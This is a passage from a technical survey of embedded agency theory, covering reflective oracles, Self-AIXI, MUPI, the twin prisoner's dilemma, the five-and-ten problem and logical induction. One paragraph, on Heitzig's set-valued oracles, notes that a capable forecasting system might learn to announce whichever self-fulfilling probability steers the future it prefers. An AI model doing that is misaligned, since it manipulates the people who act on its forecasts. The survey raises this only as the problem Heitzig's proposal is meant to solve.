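In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), including Leike and Taylor, return to Kalai and Lehrer's original question. They say the 2016 version did not fully state or prove a solution. They construct a strategy that represents complete uncertainty about an opponent. This strategy belongs to the class and gives any sequence of moves at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any other strategy in the class gives it. Their construction uses a machine that has its own code and queries the oracle about its own past probabilities, so it never has to simulate itself.

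Bayesian players with these beliefs eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium in any computable repeated game that they know. In matching pennies, players who care almost only about the current round eventually choose heads about half the time. This is surprising, because a Bayesian player always has a best response that doesn't involve randomizing.

Two older results seemed to rule this out. John Nachbar showed that several reasonable conditions on a class of strategies can't all hold together. One condition is that every randomized strategy has a deterministic counterpart in the class, which only takes actions that the randomized one takes with more than some minimum probability. The reflective class breaks this condition because it contains a strategy that, at step t, predicts what machine number t is likely to do and does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the class appears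 somewhere in the list of machines, so each one takes an action at some step that the predicting strategy would never take.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed that players almost never learn to predict each other if their payoffs are shifted by small random amounts. Players in matching pennies randomize only when heads and tails look exactly equally good, and a random shift almost always breaks the tie. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable, so it cannot include payoffs shifted by arbitrary real numbers. They add that the oracle can create exact ties through the probabilities it assigns to machines that never stop. This reply protects the theorem, but it also shows how much the result depends on the oracle, which lets players randomize in the right proportions by adjusting their beliefs until they are indifferent.

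### Rules that cover only part of the data

Kusum's results show that a predictor can also gain from being in its own class when no other agents are involved. Ordinary Solomonoff induction can miss the rule that every second bit repeats the one before it, and this failure causes joint AIXI's trouble with copied actions. Kusum proves that the reflective predictor learns every computable rule of this kind, even if the other bits follow no computable pattern.

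The proof compares the predictor with a hypothesis that borrows its forecasts:

```
where the rule makes a prediction:     use the rule
everywhere else:                       use the reflective predictor's own forecast
```

The predictor is in the class, so this hybrid is too, and it has positive weight in the predictor's mixture. The hybrid can therefore outperform the predictor only by a limited total amount. The two differ only where the rule applies, so the predictor's forecasts there must approach the rule's. This argument fails for ordinary Solomonoff induction, because none of its hypotheses can reproduce its forecasts for the bits the rule doesn't cover.

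The theorem also covers rules that only give a range, such as "the chance of a 1 is now between 20% and 40%". Suppose the program for the rule, plus a constant that doesn't depend on the rule, comes to 100 bits. Then the expected number of times the forecast misses the range by more than 10 percentage points is at most about 3,500, however long the sequence is. Normalized Solomonoff induction also learns rules that name the exact bit, but whether it learns rules that give probabilities is still unknown. Kusum proves that the reflective predictor learns both kinds.

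A similar argument shows that the reflective predictor is calibrated on every sequence. If it keeps giving a 1 a probability of around 70%, then about 70% of those bits will be 1s in the long run. Otherwise, a hypothesis that shifted all these forecasts slightly up or down would beat it by an unlimited amount. (Logical inductors have related properties.)

Kusum also asks whether the predictor's forecasts contain enough information to reconstruct every hypothesis in its class. This is unknown for the standard reflective predictor, but another predictor can be built whose forecasts encode every hypothesis in its class, including the predictor itself. It stores each hypothesis's forecasts in its own predictions for histories such as 0, 10, 110 and 1110. No sequence begins with more than one of these histories, so the storage changes at most one prediction on any sequence. The new predictor therefore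 gives every string at least a third of the probability that the original one did.

### What the oracle leaves undecided

No physical agent has a reflective oracle. A real program can approximate a limit-computable one, but the program can't compute how far its current answers are from the final ones. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor conclude that real systems will have to reason about one another while uncertain about mathematical facts, the problem that logical induction addresses.

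The answer rule also leaves the oracle with choices. The liar machine has one consistent answer, but a machine that outputs whatever the oracle answers has three:

```
T = O(T, 0.5)

the oracle always answers 1        T always outputs 1          consistent
the oracle always answers 0        T always outputs 0          consistent
the oracle flips a fair coin       T outputs 1 half the time   consistent
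```

This machine is like the agent at the fork who takes whichever path the forecast predicts. Games have the same ambiguity. If two drivers meet on a narrow road and each only wants to keep to the same side as the other, both keeping left and both keeping right are equilibria. Each equilibrium has its own oracle, and nothing in the drivers' programs or preferences determines which oracle they have.

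The oracle's answers are even less constrained for machines that never stop. Wyeth and colleagues point out that its answers about such a machine could encode any probabilities, including ones that no program can compute. Some reflective oracles are therefore not limit-computable. The class contains every computable environment whichever oracle one chooses, but Wyeth and colleagues leave open which other environments it always contains.

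The results for several players assume that everyone consults the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this hard to justify for separate people, although they speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. The assumption makes more sense for one agent predicting itself, which can use the same oracle to form beliefs about its own actions and its environment. The agent can learn about its environment even if the environment doesn't use the oracle.

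#### Reporting a set of answers

When a question has several consistent answers, a predictor can stop choosing among them. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) develops this idea for AI systems that answer people's questions, where a forecast can change what it describes. Suppose a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will read the answer. Announcing a probability of 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 would make that probability correct, although 0.8 is unstable. Any number the system picks influences the company's future, and a capable system might learn to pick the number that leads to the future it prefers.

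Heitzig proposes that the system report a set of probabilities instead. The set must contain exactly the probabilities that could result if readers acted on all or part of it. Several sets may meet this condition, but the Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that one of them is contained in all the others, and the system must report that one. If the answer can't influence the outcome, the set contains a single number.

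The procedure for finding the set starts with what would happen if the system gave no answer, then repeatedly adds the outcomes of announcing any part of the set so far. In Heitzig's worked example, the startup has a 40% chance of success if the system stays silent. The final set is the range from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus scattered points up to 0.40. It includes the pessimistic forecast of 0.1 but leaves out 0.8 and 0.9, because the process starts too low to reach them. A variant that must include every self-fulfilling number gives the whole range from 0.1 to 0.9. Heitzig regards the choice between the two versions as a real modelling decision, which the rule leaves to the system's designers.

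The proposal would be hard to apply directly to reflective oracles. A founder can read a range and decide for herself, but a machine that consults a reflective oracle needs a 0 or a 1 to take its next step. The reflective predictor also relies on every hypothesis giving a single probability for the next bit. If hypotheses gave sets of probabilities instead, the proofs that the predictor belongs to its own hypothesis class would need a different basis.

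## Self-AIXI and MUPI: agents that choose while predicting their own actions

Reflective AIXI can share a world with copies of itself, but its plans still assume it will pick the best action at every later step. An agent could instead choose only its next action and predict its later ones the same way it predicts everything else. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2023) introduced an agent that does this, called Self-AIXI.

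### One choice at a time

AIXI searches through every possible course of action and starts again after each percept, so it wastes most of its computation. Practical systems such as MuZero, which learns to play board and video games, save computation by training a policy to predict the moves a search would find. Self-AIXI is an idealized agent that relies on such predictions as much as possible.

Self-AIXI has two separate sets of beliefs, a mixture over environments (ξ), like AIXI's, and a mixture over the policies it might be following (ζ). It updates the weights of environments only on percepts and the weights of policies only on its actions.

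AIXI and Self-AIXI both pick the action a with the highest expected total reward, but they calculate the total differently:

```
AIXI:        reward expected from a, then from the best possible later actions
Self-AIXI:   reward expected from a, then from the later actions that ζ predicts
```

Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ, a number between 0 and 1. Self-AIXI does not use the probability that ζ gives to the current action when choosing, so it could choose in the same way even if Levi is right that an agent cannot assign probabilities to its own actions while deliberating about them.

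Although Self-AIXI chooses only one action at a time, its predictions of its later actions improve along with its choices. Suppose it starts out predicting that it will act at random. Its first choices are then the actions that would be best if random actions followed. As these choices enter its history, ζ learns to predict choices of that quality, so the next choices are the actions that would be best if those better choices followed, and so on. In experiments by Catt and colleagues, a practical approximation of Self-AIXI did better than a similar approximation of AIXI in three environments and equally well in two others.

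They also prove that Self-AIXI's expected reward approaches AIXI's as it learns, given two assumptions. The first is that the policies in the mixture ζ include Self-AIXI's own, which is the grain of truth condition applied to the agent itself. They give no example of a class of policies that meets this condition. Adding Self-AIXI's policy to the class may not work, because that changes ζ, and the policy depends partly on ζ. A reflective oracle solves this problem, since machines that consult it can compute both the policy and the mixture. The second assumption is harder to justify because it concerns what the agent would do in off-policy histories.

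### Sink or swim

*Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) gives an example in which this assumption fails. An agent on an island would like to be on the next island, but it would much rather stay where it is than drown. If it jumped in, it could easily swim across, but it could also choose to sink.

AIXI would plan to jump and then swim, but Self-AIXI has to predict whether it would swim. Suppose the far island is worth 1, staying is worth 0.8 and drowning is worth 0. If Self-AIXI gives itself a 50% chance of swimming once it is in the water, jumping is worth only 0.5, so it stays. It would jump only if it put this chance above 80%.

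Self-AIXI's doubt is unfounded. In the water, it would compare 1 for swimming with 0 for sinking, and it would swim. But it never finds this out, even though the true policy is in the class, because "stay, but swim if in the water" fits its history exactly as well as "stay, but sink if in the water". The relative weights of these two policies therefore never change.

Catt and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the agent is "sensible off-policy". The agent's shortfall is the gap between the value of the best plan and the value of its predicted behaviour. Roughly, the expected shortfall after any action must be less than 1/γ times the shortfall after the actions the agent really takes. If γ is 0.9, the limit is about 1.11 times. On the island, if we ignore the cost of a short delay, the shortfall is 0.2 after staying and 0.5 after jumping, which is 2.5 times as much. Wyeth objects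 that the condition almost assumes the conclusion, because it requires the agent to know that it would swim even though it has never jumped in.

Catt and colleagues conjectured that the condition holds except in some exotic cases. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) disproved this. For some choices of the universal computer that defines the Solomonoff prior, there is a computable environment in which Self-AIXI never converges to the policy that is best by its own beliefs, even though the prior contains a grain of truth. The result also covers agents that plan any fixed number of their own actions before they rely on predictions. An agent that plans two actions would get across the water, but it would fail on a longer version of the problem. Agents that plan further and further ahead as time passes do converge.

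Planning ahead has its own drawback, because it assumes the agent will control its later actions. Wyeth describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms can flip bits in its memory and make it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back into these rooms, each time planning to behave properly. An agent that predicts its later actions can learn that it misbehaves there and stay out. Such an agent is right to doubt its later actions at the disaster site, though the same doubt is a mistake on the island. Wyeth thinks some trade-off of this kind may be unavoidable.

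### One model for actions and percepts

Wyeth's own proposal, self-reflective AIXI, chooses one action at a time, like Self-AIXI. It uses a single predictor for the whole sequence of actions and percepts, as joint AIXI does, but this predictor is reflective Solomonoff induction. The agent evaluates each action using a form of evidential decision theory, in which it adds the action to its history and predicts everything that would follow, including its own later actions.

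With the oracle, the agent's own policy is among its hypotheses, so its predictions become accurate in the histories it produces. Nobody has proved this for joint AIXI. The agent also learns about action corruption without the repair that AIXI needs, because a room where its actions go wrong is another pattern in its data. But if something always swaps two of its actions, it does not learn to compensate, because it selects the action it wants carried out and the swap produces the other one.

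An agent that read its own source code might become certain of its next action. It would then have to predict what follows from an action it knows it won't take. The reflective predictor never assigns a finite history a probability of exactly zero, so this prediction is always defined. Wyeth leaves open what happens to the prediction when the probability becomes extremely small.

#### Why separate and joint beliefs nearly agree

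One might expect a single model to produce very different beliefs from two separate ones. Wyeth shows that with a reflective oracle they agree up to a constant factor. For every history h:

```
joint(h)     ≥  c1 × separate(h)
separate(h)  ≥  c2 × joint(h)
```

Here joint(h) is the probability that the single model assigns to the history h, and separate(h) is the probability that a policy mixture and an environment mixture together assign to h. The constants c1 and c2 are positive and do not depend on the history.

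The first line holds because combining the two separate mixtures produces a predictor of whole histories that a machine with the oracle can run, so the joint mixture includes it with positive weight. The second line holds because the joint mixture can be split into its predictions of actions and its predictions of percepts. A machine with the oracle can compute each half, so the separate mixtures include them. This step can fail without the oracle, because the conditional predictions of a lower semicomputable mixture need not be lower semicomputable.

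If both constants were 1/1000, neither kind of agent could fall more than about 10 bits behind the other in total, however long the history. Wyeth concludes that Self-AIXI can approximately learn that it is embedded, and self-reflective AIXI can learn that it is not. The choice between them depends on which possibility the agent finds more likely at first.

The difference can still matter for actions that the agent rarely takes. Ordinary experience soon outweighs a factor of 1,000, but an agent that never jumps into the water gets no experience of jumping. Two agents whose beliefs about whole histories nearly agree may therefore disagree completely about what would happen if they jumped.

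### How much self-trust is enough

Wyeth also wanted to show that an agent that trusts itself enough will do almost as well as AIXI when AIXI's assumptions are true. If the agent correctly predicts what it would do in every history, each choice accounts for what would really follow, and its whole policy is optimal. The proposed theorem relaxes the requirement of perfect prediction. It assumes that the true environment is deterministic and that the joint model gives every history at least 1 − δ times its true probability. If δ is small enough, the agent is supposed to be nearly optimal.

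Wyeth has since marked the theorem as broken and doubts that it is true as stated. The proof assumes that the agent estimates the value of all its options nearly correctly, but the agent can greatly underestimate the value of actions it would not take.

For example, suppose the agent on the island is 99.9% sure of the true environment and of its own policy, which is to stay. The other 0.1% is in hypotheses where it jumps and then sinks. To evaluate jumping, the agent assumes that it has jumped, which rules out everything it was 99.9% sure of. Only the 0.1% is left, so it expects to drown. It stays, just as it predicted, and gets 0.8 instead of 1. Making the 0.1% smaller would not change this.

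Self-trust therefore has to cover what the agent would do after actions it doesn't expect to take. Wyeth suggests that a specially chosen "cooperative" oracle might repair the theorem.

### Exploring at random

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) avoids the problem with a version of Self-AIXI that usually takes the action it rates highest but, with a small probability τ, picks an action at random. Kim and Lee prove that this agent eventually comes within a small margin of the best possible policy, without assuming that the agent is sensible off-policy. The proof still assumes that the environment and the agent's policy are in the agent's classes. The result does not conflict with the counterexample of Meulemans and colleagues, because the agent in that example never explores at random.

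The proof works roughly like this:

1. The agent's predictions become accurate for the histories it produces, because its beliefs contain a grain of truth.
2. Random exploration gives every short sequence of actions some probability. With two actions and τ = 10%, each action has a probability of at least 5%, and any three in a row have a probability of at least 1 in 8,000.
3. Large errors about such a sequence would therefore show up as errors in the agent's overall predictions. In this example they can be at most 16,000 times as large, so they shrink to zero too.
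4. At each point along these sequences, the agent's usual choice is then nearly the best single step.
5. The agent's total shortfall is at most the sum of these small one-step losses, plus a remainder for the distant future, which discounting makes small.

On the island, the agent would eventually jump by accident and discover that it can swim. The final margin depends on τ because the random actions reduce the agent's reward.

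Kim and Lee developed this method for another agent, AIQI, which has no model of its environment. For each available action, AIQI predicts the total reward over the next H steps directly from its history. These totals depend on what it does in those steps, so its reward predictions include predictions about its own behavior. With γ = 0.9, their theorem guarantees a final shortfall of at most 0.1 only if AIQI explores at most once in a thousand steps. AIQI can go wrong if it learns from a history that another policy produced, because it may then estimate each action's value as if that policy will continue.

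Both guarantees compare the agent with the best policy from wherever it has ended up. If one action is always fatal, an agent that explores at random forever will eventually take it. It still counts as optimal afterwards, because no policy could do better once the agent is dead. Catt and colleagues chose a weaker standard for Self-AIXI, noting that agents that meet some stronger standards are certain to die.

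### Universes that contain the agent

In Self-AIXI, actions never change the weights of environments. Meulemans and colleagues remove this restriction in a framework called MUPI, short for "embedded universal predictive intelligence". Its hypotheses are universes, which give probabilities for the agent's actions as well as its percepts, so each universe describes the agent and its surroundings together. The agent is inside its own model in this sense, but the model still divides history into actions and percepts, as AIXI's does.

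As in joint AIXI, the action the agent considers changes the weights of its hypotheses. If every universe is deterministic, each one already fixes what the agent will do. In that case, the agent evaluates an action by excluding every universe in which it does something else and working out how much reward it gets in the rest. It then takes the action whose remaining universes give it the most reward. Meulemans and colleagues describe such agents as acting as if their actions decided which universe they live in.

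This matters most when an agent's environment contains similar agents. Two AI systems built from the same base model may behave alike, and so may relatives who share genes or strangers who have found the same solution to a problem. What an agent learns about itself is then evidence about the others, and vice versa.

The framework measures this connection by comparing a universe's prior probability with the probability it would have if beliefs about the policy and the environment were independent. Suppose a policy has a probability of 1/8, and so does an environment that contains a copy of it. If the two were independent, the universe that combines them would have a probability of 1/64. If the agent gives it 1/16 instead, the degree of similarity is the base-2 logarithm of 4, or 2 bits. The agent's total prediction error in that universe is then at most 4 bits, compared with at most 6 bits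 for an agent with independent beliefs. These are upper limits, so the two agents may predict equally well. But on average over all universes, weighted by the prior, the agent with connected beliefs never predicts worse.

A Solomonoff prior gives shorter programs more weight, so it always connects the agent with its surroundings to some extent. For example, a program for a universe with two identical agents needs to describe the agent only once, so it can be roughly half as long as one for a universe with two different agents of similar complexity.

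### The twin prisoner's dilemma

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent plays one round against an exact copy of itself. It cares only about its own reward:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | agent 2, twin 2 | agent 0, twin 3 |
| Agent defects | agent 3, twin 0 | agent 1, twin 1 |

An agent that uses causal decision theory defects, because defecting earns 1 more whatever the twin does. If the agent uses evidential decision theory and is certain that the other player is a copy, it expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates.

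An agent that is unsure can still work out what to do. Let p be its probability that the other player is a copy, and let c be the probability that a player who isn't a copy will cooperate. Then:

```
cooperate:    p × 2  +  (1 − p) × 2c
defect:       p × 1  +  (1 − p) × (1 + 2c)
difference:   2p − 1
```

The agent should cooperate if p is above one half, whatever c is.

Meulemans and colleagues show how two agents could reach this point without being told that they are copies. The agents play repeatedly but care only about the current round. Each gives some prior weight to the other being a copy, and the rest to the other having an independently chosen policy. Because copies always make the same move and independent players match only by chance, each matching move is evidence that they are copies.

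Suppose each agent starts with p at 30%. Because p is below one half, both defect in the first round. If 60% of policies, weighted by the prior, defect in the first round, p rises to about 42%, so both defect again. If 40% of policies defect in both of the first two rounds, p rises to about 52%, and both agents cooperate from the third round on.

The two copies might also never cooperate. If policies that keep defecting forever have half the prior weight, long runs of mutual defection are too common to be strong evidence, so the probability never rises above about 46% and the copies defect forever. Whether the agents cooperate therefore depends on their priors, even though the two agents are identical to each other in both cases.

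### Equilibria between similar agents

Mutual cooperation between the twins can't be a Nash equilibrium, because either one would gain by defecting if the other stayed the same. Meulemans and colleagues define a different kind of stability, the subjective embedded equilibrium. It has two conditions:

- each agent's policy is the best one according to its own beliefs, which may treat its actions as evidence about the others;
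- each agent's predictions match what actually happens.

They prove that their agents approach such equilibria in endlessly repeated games where everyone sees all the moves and knows their own rewards. For any small margin, the agents are very likely to meet the equilibrium conditions to within that margin from some round onward. Each agent's beliefs must contain a grain of truth and must give every possible history and action positive probability, or the agent could not work out what an unlikely action would imply. If all the agents also have the same model, they approach an embedded equilibrium, in which they agree on what a change of action would indicate about the others.

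#### The reflective universal inductor

The theorem needs a class of universes that includes universes containing these agents. Reflective oracles can provide one. Meulemans and colleagues also construct an alternative, the reflective universal inductor, and prove that it exists. A reflective oracle answers queries about any machine, whereas the inductor's oracle only answers whether the inductor's own probability for a given next bit, after a given history, is greater than p. The inductor is a mixture over machines that can query this oracle, so its forecasts must account for agents that rely on those same forecasts.

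The inductor has an advantage over a reflective oracle because it leaves out the probability that a machine never stops, as ordinary Solomonoff induction does. But all agents that use it must share a prior, and each may ask it only a limited number of questions per action. These agents can therefore only approximate the best policy, though they may plan further ahead and more accurately as time passes. It is unknown whether a given prior allows more than one such inductor.

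#### What the convergence theorem leaves open

Agents in a subjective embedded equilibrium don't necessarily do well. The second condition tests beliefs only against what happens, so an agent may hold any belief about actions it never takes. If the agents also have to learn what their rewards depend on, then for any set of deterministic policies, however foolish, some set of beliefs makes it a subjective embedded equilibrium. For example, each agent might have a dogmatic prior like those of the two matching-pennies players. Subjective Nash equilibria, the corresponding concept for agents like AIXI, have the same weakness.

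Cooperation between the twins also depends on what an agent believes its twin would do if the agent defected, and an agent that always cooperates never tests this belief. Suppose an agent is almost certain that both will cooperate. If it assigns the tiny remaining probability to both defecting, it expects 1 from defecting and prefers to cooperate. If it assigns that probability to defecting while its twin cooperates, it expects 3 from defecting and defects.

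### Whether to treat a choice as evidence

A causal decision theorist will object that these agents treat evidence of a good result as a way to cause it. The twin chooses separately, so nothing the agent does can affect the twin's choice. If the twin cooperates with probability q, cooperating earns the agent 2q on average and defecting earns it 2q + 1. Cooperating may be evidence that the twin cooperates too, but it still earns 1 less than defecting. An agent in the same framework could follow this reasoning by updating its beliefs about universes only on its percepts and never on its own actions.

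Meulemans and colleagues accept that the link between the twins' moves is informational and not causal. Their main reply is that a causal calculation includes impossible outcomes when it lets the choices of two copies differ. If the agent considers an action that its policy would never take, it should conclude that it is in a different universe from the one it expected, where its twin's policy may also differ. They add that the connection between the twins is not an arbitrary assumption, because a preference for simple hypotheses already favours universes with identical agents.

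They also give a practical reason for their choice, which is that current AI models estimate conditional probabilities and it is hard to make them represent interventions. This explains why the framework suits such models, but it doesn't show that evidential reasoning is right.

The causal theorist can again treat the calculation as a tool rather than a description of the world. The evidence can't show whether this is right, because a dualistic agent can also cooperate, for a different reason. Meulemans and colleagues construct one that gives some weight to an environment in which the other player copies its move. This agent learns to cooperate under nearly the same conditions as the embedded agents, but it believes that its cooperation makes the other player cooperate. That belief is false, though it never leads to a wrong prediction. Meulemans and colleagues argue that the embedded agent's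 belief is better founded, since a large prior weight on a copying environment is hard to justify.

The reply about impossible outcomes doesn't help with the parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats, because an uninfected person can also pet a kitten. If the agent can perceive its own fondness for cats, and the parasite affects petting only through this fondness, then petting adds no further evidence of infection, and even an evidential agent can pet the kitten. If it can't perceive the fondness, its model still treats petting as evidence of infection, so it may needlessly avoid the kitten.

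## Logical inductors and proof-based agents: self-reference with finite computation

Self-AIXI and MUPI rely on priors or oracles that no computer can implement. An ordinary program can also reason about itself if it has its own source code and can prove theorems about what that code does. But it may misjudge an action because it won't take that action, as Self-AIXI does on the island.

### The five-and-ten problem

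Suppose an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. Demski and Garrabrant write the agent and its world as two programs, each of which can refer to the other's code:

```
agent:   search for a proof that, for some x greater than y,
             taking the $5 pays x and taking the $10 pays y
         if the search finds one, take the $5
         otherwise, take the $10

world:   if the agent takes the $10, pay 10
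         if the agent takes the $5, pay 5
```

If the search lasts long enough, it succeeds and the agent takes the $5, even though the $10 is better.

The reason is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to Peano arithmetic (PA), the usual axioms for the whole numbers, and to similar systems. For any sentence P:

```
if PA proves "if PA proves P, then P", then PA proves P
```

Let P be "If the agent takes the $5, it gets 5, and if it takes the $10, it gets 0". The agent, which reasons in PA, can argue as follows:

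1. Suppose PA proves P.
2. A long enough search will find a proof of P.
3. P rates the $5 above the $10, so the agent takes the $5 and gets 5. The first half of P is therefore true.
4. The agent doesn't take the $10. In logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, so the second half of P is true as well.
5. Therefore, if PA proves P, then P.
6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.

The search finds this proof, and the agent takes the $5.

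Every step is valid, and P is true because the agent never takes the $10. The mistake is to treat "if it takes the $10, it gets 0" as information about what the agent would get by taking the $10. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The agent rejects the $10 because of the proof, which works because the agent rejects the $10, and thinking for longer doesn't help.

They admit that the example is somewhat contrived, because this agent takes the $5 whenever it finds a proof of the right form. A fairer agent would look for any proof of what both actions pay, then take the action that pays more. If it tried short proofs first, it would take the $10, since the payoffs follow almost directly from the world's code. But if someone rewrote that code to compute the same payoffs in a much more complicated way, the proof that derives the payoffs from the code would become long. The spurious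 proof would hardly grow, because it doesn't depend on how the code computes the payoffs, so the agent might find it first.

#### Uncertainty and exploration

An agent that uses probabilities has a similar problem. If it is certain that it won't take the $10, its expected payoff given that it takes the $10 is zero divided by zero.

A little uncertainty makes the calculation possible, but the answer may still be unreasonable. In one of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, an agent is confident that it always takes the left path. It believes it would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, in which case it would probably come to harm. It therefore expects the right path to be bad and goes left, even if the right path is better.

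The agent could instead occasionally try each action at random. It must not be able to predict when it will do this, or it could treat the experiments as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices. But random experiments can mislead the agent. Suppose it applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. The interviewer may overlook a rare, random theft but would never hire an agent that steals as a policy. The agent's experiments would then wrongly suggest that stealing is profitable.

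People have no trouble taking the $10. Someone who imagines taking the $5 might think, "I'd have to be blind!", but that prediction still makes the $5 look bad. Demski and Garrabrant also point out that the right answer is easy to see from outside. Whoever writes down the problem has already divided the world into an agent and a space where other agents could go, but the agent can't observe that division from inside.

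### Löb's theorem and trust in proofs

An agent that acts on proofs in Peano arithmetic (PA) relies on whatever PA proves being true. To justify this within PA, it would have to prove "if PA proves P, then P" for every sentence P. By Löb's theorem, PA can prove this statement only for sentences P that it can also prove. If PA could prove it for every sentence, PA could therefore prove 0 = 1 and would be inconsistent.

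This makes it hard for an agent to approve a successor. Suppose the successor will act only when it has proved that its action is safe. To approve it without checking each future action, the original agent must prove that any action the successor proves safe really is safe. If both use PA, Löb's theorem prevents the original agent from proving this in general. The agent could approve a successor with weaker axioms, but that successor could approve only a still weaker one. An agent faces the same problem when deciding whether to rely on its own future proofs. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle.

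Human mathematicians usually trust their future reasoning without proving that it is reliable. An agent could do the same if it had well-founded probabilities for mathematical statements, including ones about itself.

### Probabilities for mathematical facts

Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for logical uncertainty. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so probability theory requires anyone who is certain of the axioms to be certain of the digit too. A reasoner who hasn't calculated the digit can't meet this requirement.

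The usual argument for the laws of probability is that a bookmaker could take money from anyone who breaks them, whatever happens. But a bookmaker could also do this to a reasoner by knowing one more digit of π. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) therefore consider only bookmakers with limited computing power in *Logical Induction*.

"Logical Induction" describes a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market. Each mathematical sentence has a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents represents a probability of 70%. Prices can change every day, and a theorem prover slowly publishes new theorems.

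The bookmakers are traders, which are programs that decide each day how much to buy and sell. They face two restrictions:

- On day n, a trader must settle on its strategy within a number of steps that is at most some fixed polynomial in n, such as n².
- The amounts it trades may depend on the day's prices, but only continuously, so a tiny change in price can't make it jump from buying to selling.

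A trader's holdings may include sentences that nobody has proved or refuted. Garrabrant and colleagues value the holdings in every world that is still plausible, meaning every assignment of true and false to sentences that fits the published theorems under simple rules for "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the market if its possible losses have a fixed limit but its possible gains don't. A logical inductor is a market that no trader of this kind can exploit.

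For example, suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem prover publishes the sentence on day 10, the trader has never had more than $5 at risk and then gains 50 cents a day forever, so the market is not a logical inductor.

A trader can also profit from sentences that will never be proved or disproved. Suppose it buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents, for $5 in total. If the theorem prover then publishes "A or B", the shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world, even if neither A nor B has a proof. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that this use of worlds distinguishes logical induction from a market that pays out only on proven sentences. Prices in such a market would reflect only the chance of a proof. In a logical inductor, an unprovable sentence can have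 a positive probability, and the probabilities of a sentence and its negation sum to 1 in the limit.

#### Patterns that come before proofs

Many kinds of good reasoning follow from this condition. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this in general. The only way to check its output on input n is to run it, which takes longer as n grows. For large enough n, a logical inductor gives a high probability to "the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input n" by day n, even if running the program on that input would take until long afterwards. Otherwise, a trader could keep buying shares in these statements cheaply and collecting $1 per share when the proofs arrived.

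Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy's relationship with Srinivasa Ramanujan, who produced many correct formulas without proofs. After checking enough of them, Hardy could reasonably believe the next one before proving it.

When traders can find no pattern, the prices match the frequencies. For example, if no fast method predicts the digits of π, the inductor's probability that the nth digit is a 7 approaches 10%.

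### How the algorithm sets its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists by constructing one. On day n, it works as follows:

1. List the first n traders. A complete list is possible because a computer can go through every pair of a program and a polynomial time limit.
2. Make a copy of each trader for every whole-dollar budget, and scale down each copy's trades so that it can never lose more than its budget.
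3. Combine all the copies into one large trader. The copy of trader k with a budget of b dollars gets a weight of 1/2^(k+b). If any single trader could exploit the market, the large trader could too.
4. Search for prices at which the large trader can gain at most 1/2^n dollars from the day's trades in any world.

The large trader's total gains are then at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on, which never exceeds $1. Since the large trader can't exploit the market, no trader can.

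In the fourth step, the trades depend on the prices and the prices depend on the trades. Suppose a rule raises the price of every sentence the large trader wants to buy and lowers the price of every sentence it wants to sell, keeping all prices between $0 and $1. Because the trades vary continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it can't profit. The algorithm looks for fractions close enough to these prices.

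Reflective oracles also come from a fixed-point theorem, but they have to answer infinitely many queries consistently at once. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to finitely many sentences each day and allows a small error, so a program can find the probabilities by trying one set of values after another.

### A sentence about its own price

The market is itself a program, so there are sentences of arithmetic about its prices. For each day n, one such sentence is true exactly when its own price on that day is below 80 cents. If the price is 70 cents, the sentence is true, and a buyer gains 30 cents. If the price is 90 cents, the sentence is false, and a seller gains 90 cents.

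This is another version of the liar machine. If traders could buy at any price below 80 cents and sell at any other, no price would be stable. Continuous traders must reduce their purchases gradually as the price rises toward the threshold, so buying and selling balance at some price. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, over a series of such sentences, the price approaches 80 cents.

The price on any particular day is still either below 80 cents or not, so each sentence is definitely true or false. Suppose a fraction f of them are true and their prices are all very close to 80 cents. Then the average profit per share is roughly:

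```
always buying:    f − 0.8
always selling:   0.8 − f
```

If the fraction of true sentences stayed above 80%, buyers would profit without limit, and if it stayed below, sellers would. The fraction must therefore keep returning to about 80%. The price falls just below the threshold about four times in five, by amounts too small for any trader to predict.

Garrabrant and colleagues give a human analogy in which a friend with a very precise brain scanner asks you how likely it is that, at 10 a.m. tomorrow, you will give this very claim a probability below 80%. If you become confident that you will, you should lower your probability, and if you become confident that you won't, you should raise it. As 10 a.m. approaches, your probability should get so close to 80% that you can't tell whether the scanner will find it above or below 80%.

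A reflective oracle answers such questions with a random choice, while a logical inductor uses no randomness. Anyone with enough time could calculate the exact price and see whether the sentence is true, but the traders don't have enough time.

### Introspection and self-trust

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor learns what its own probabilities are and comes to trust its later ones. Roughly, for any series of sentences φ that a fast program can write down, these statements hold in the limit:

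```
introspection:        P_now("a < P_now(φ) < b") approaches 1 if this is clearly true
                      and 0 if it is clearly false
no expected change:   P_now(φ) ≈ E_now(P_later(φ))
self-trust:           P_now(φ, given that P_later(φ) > p) is at least about p
```

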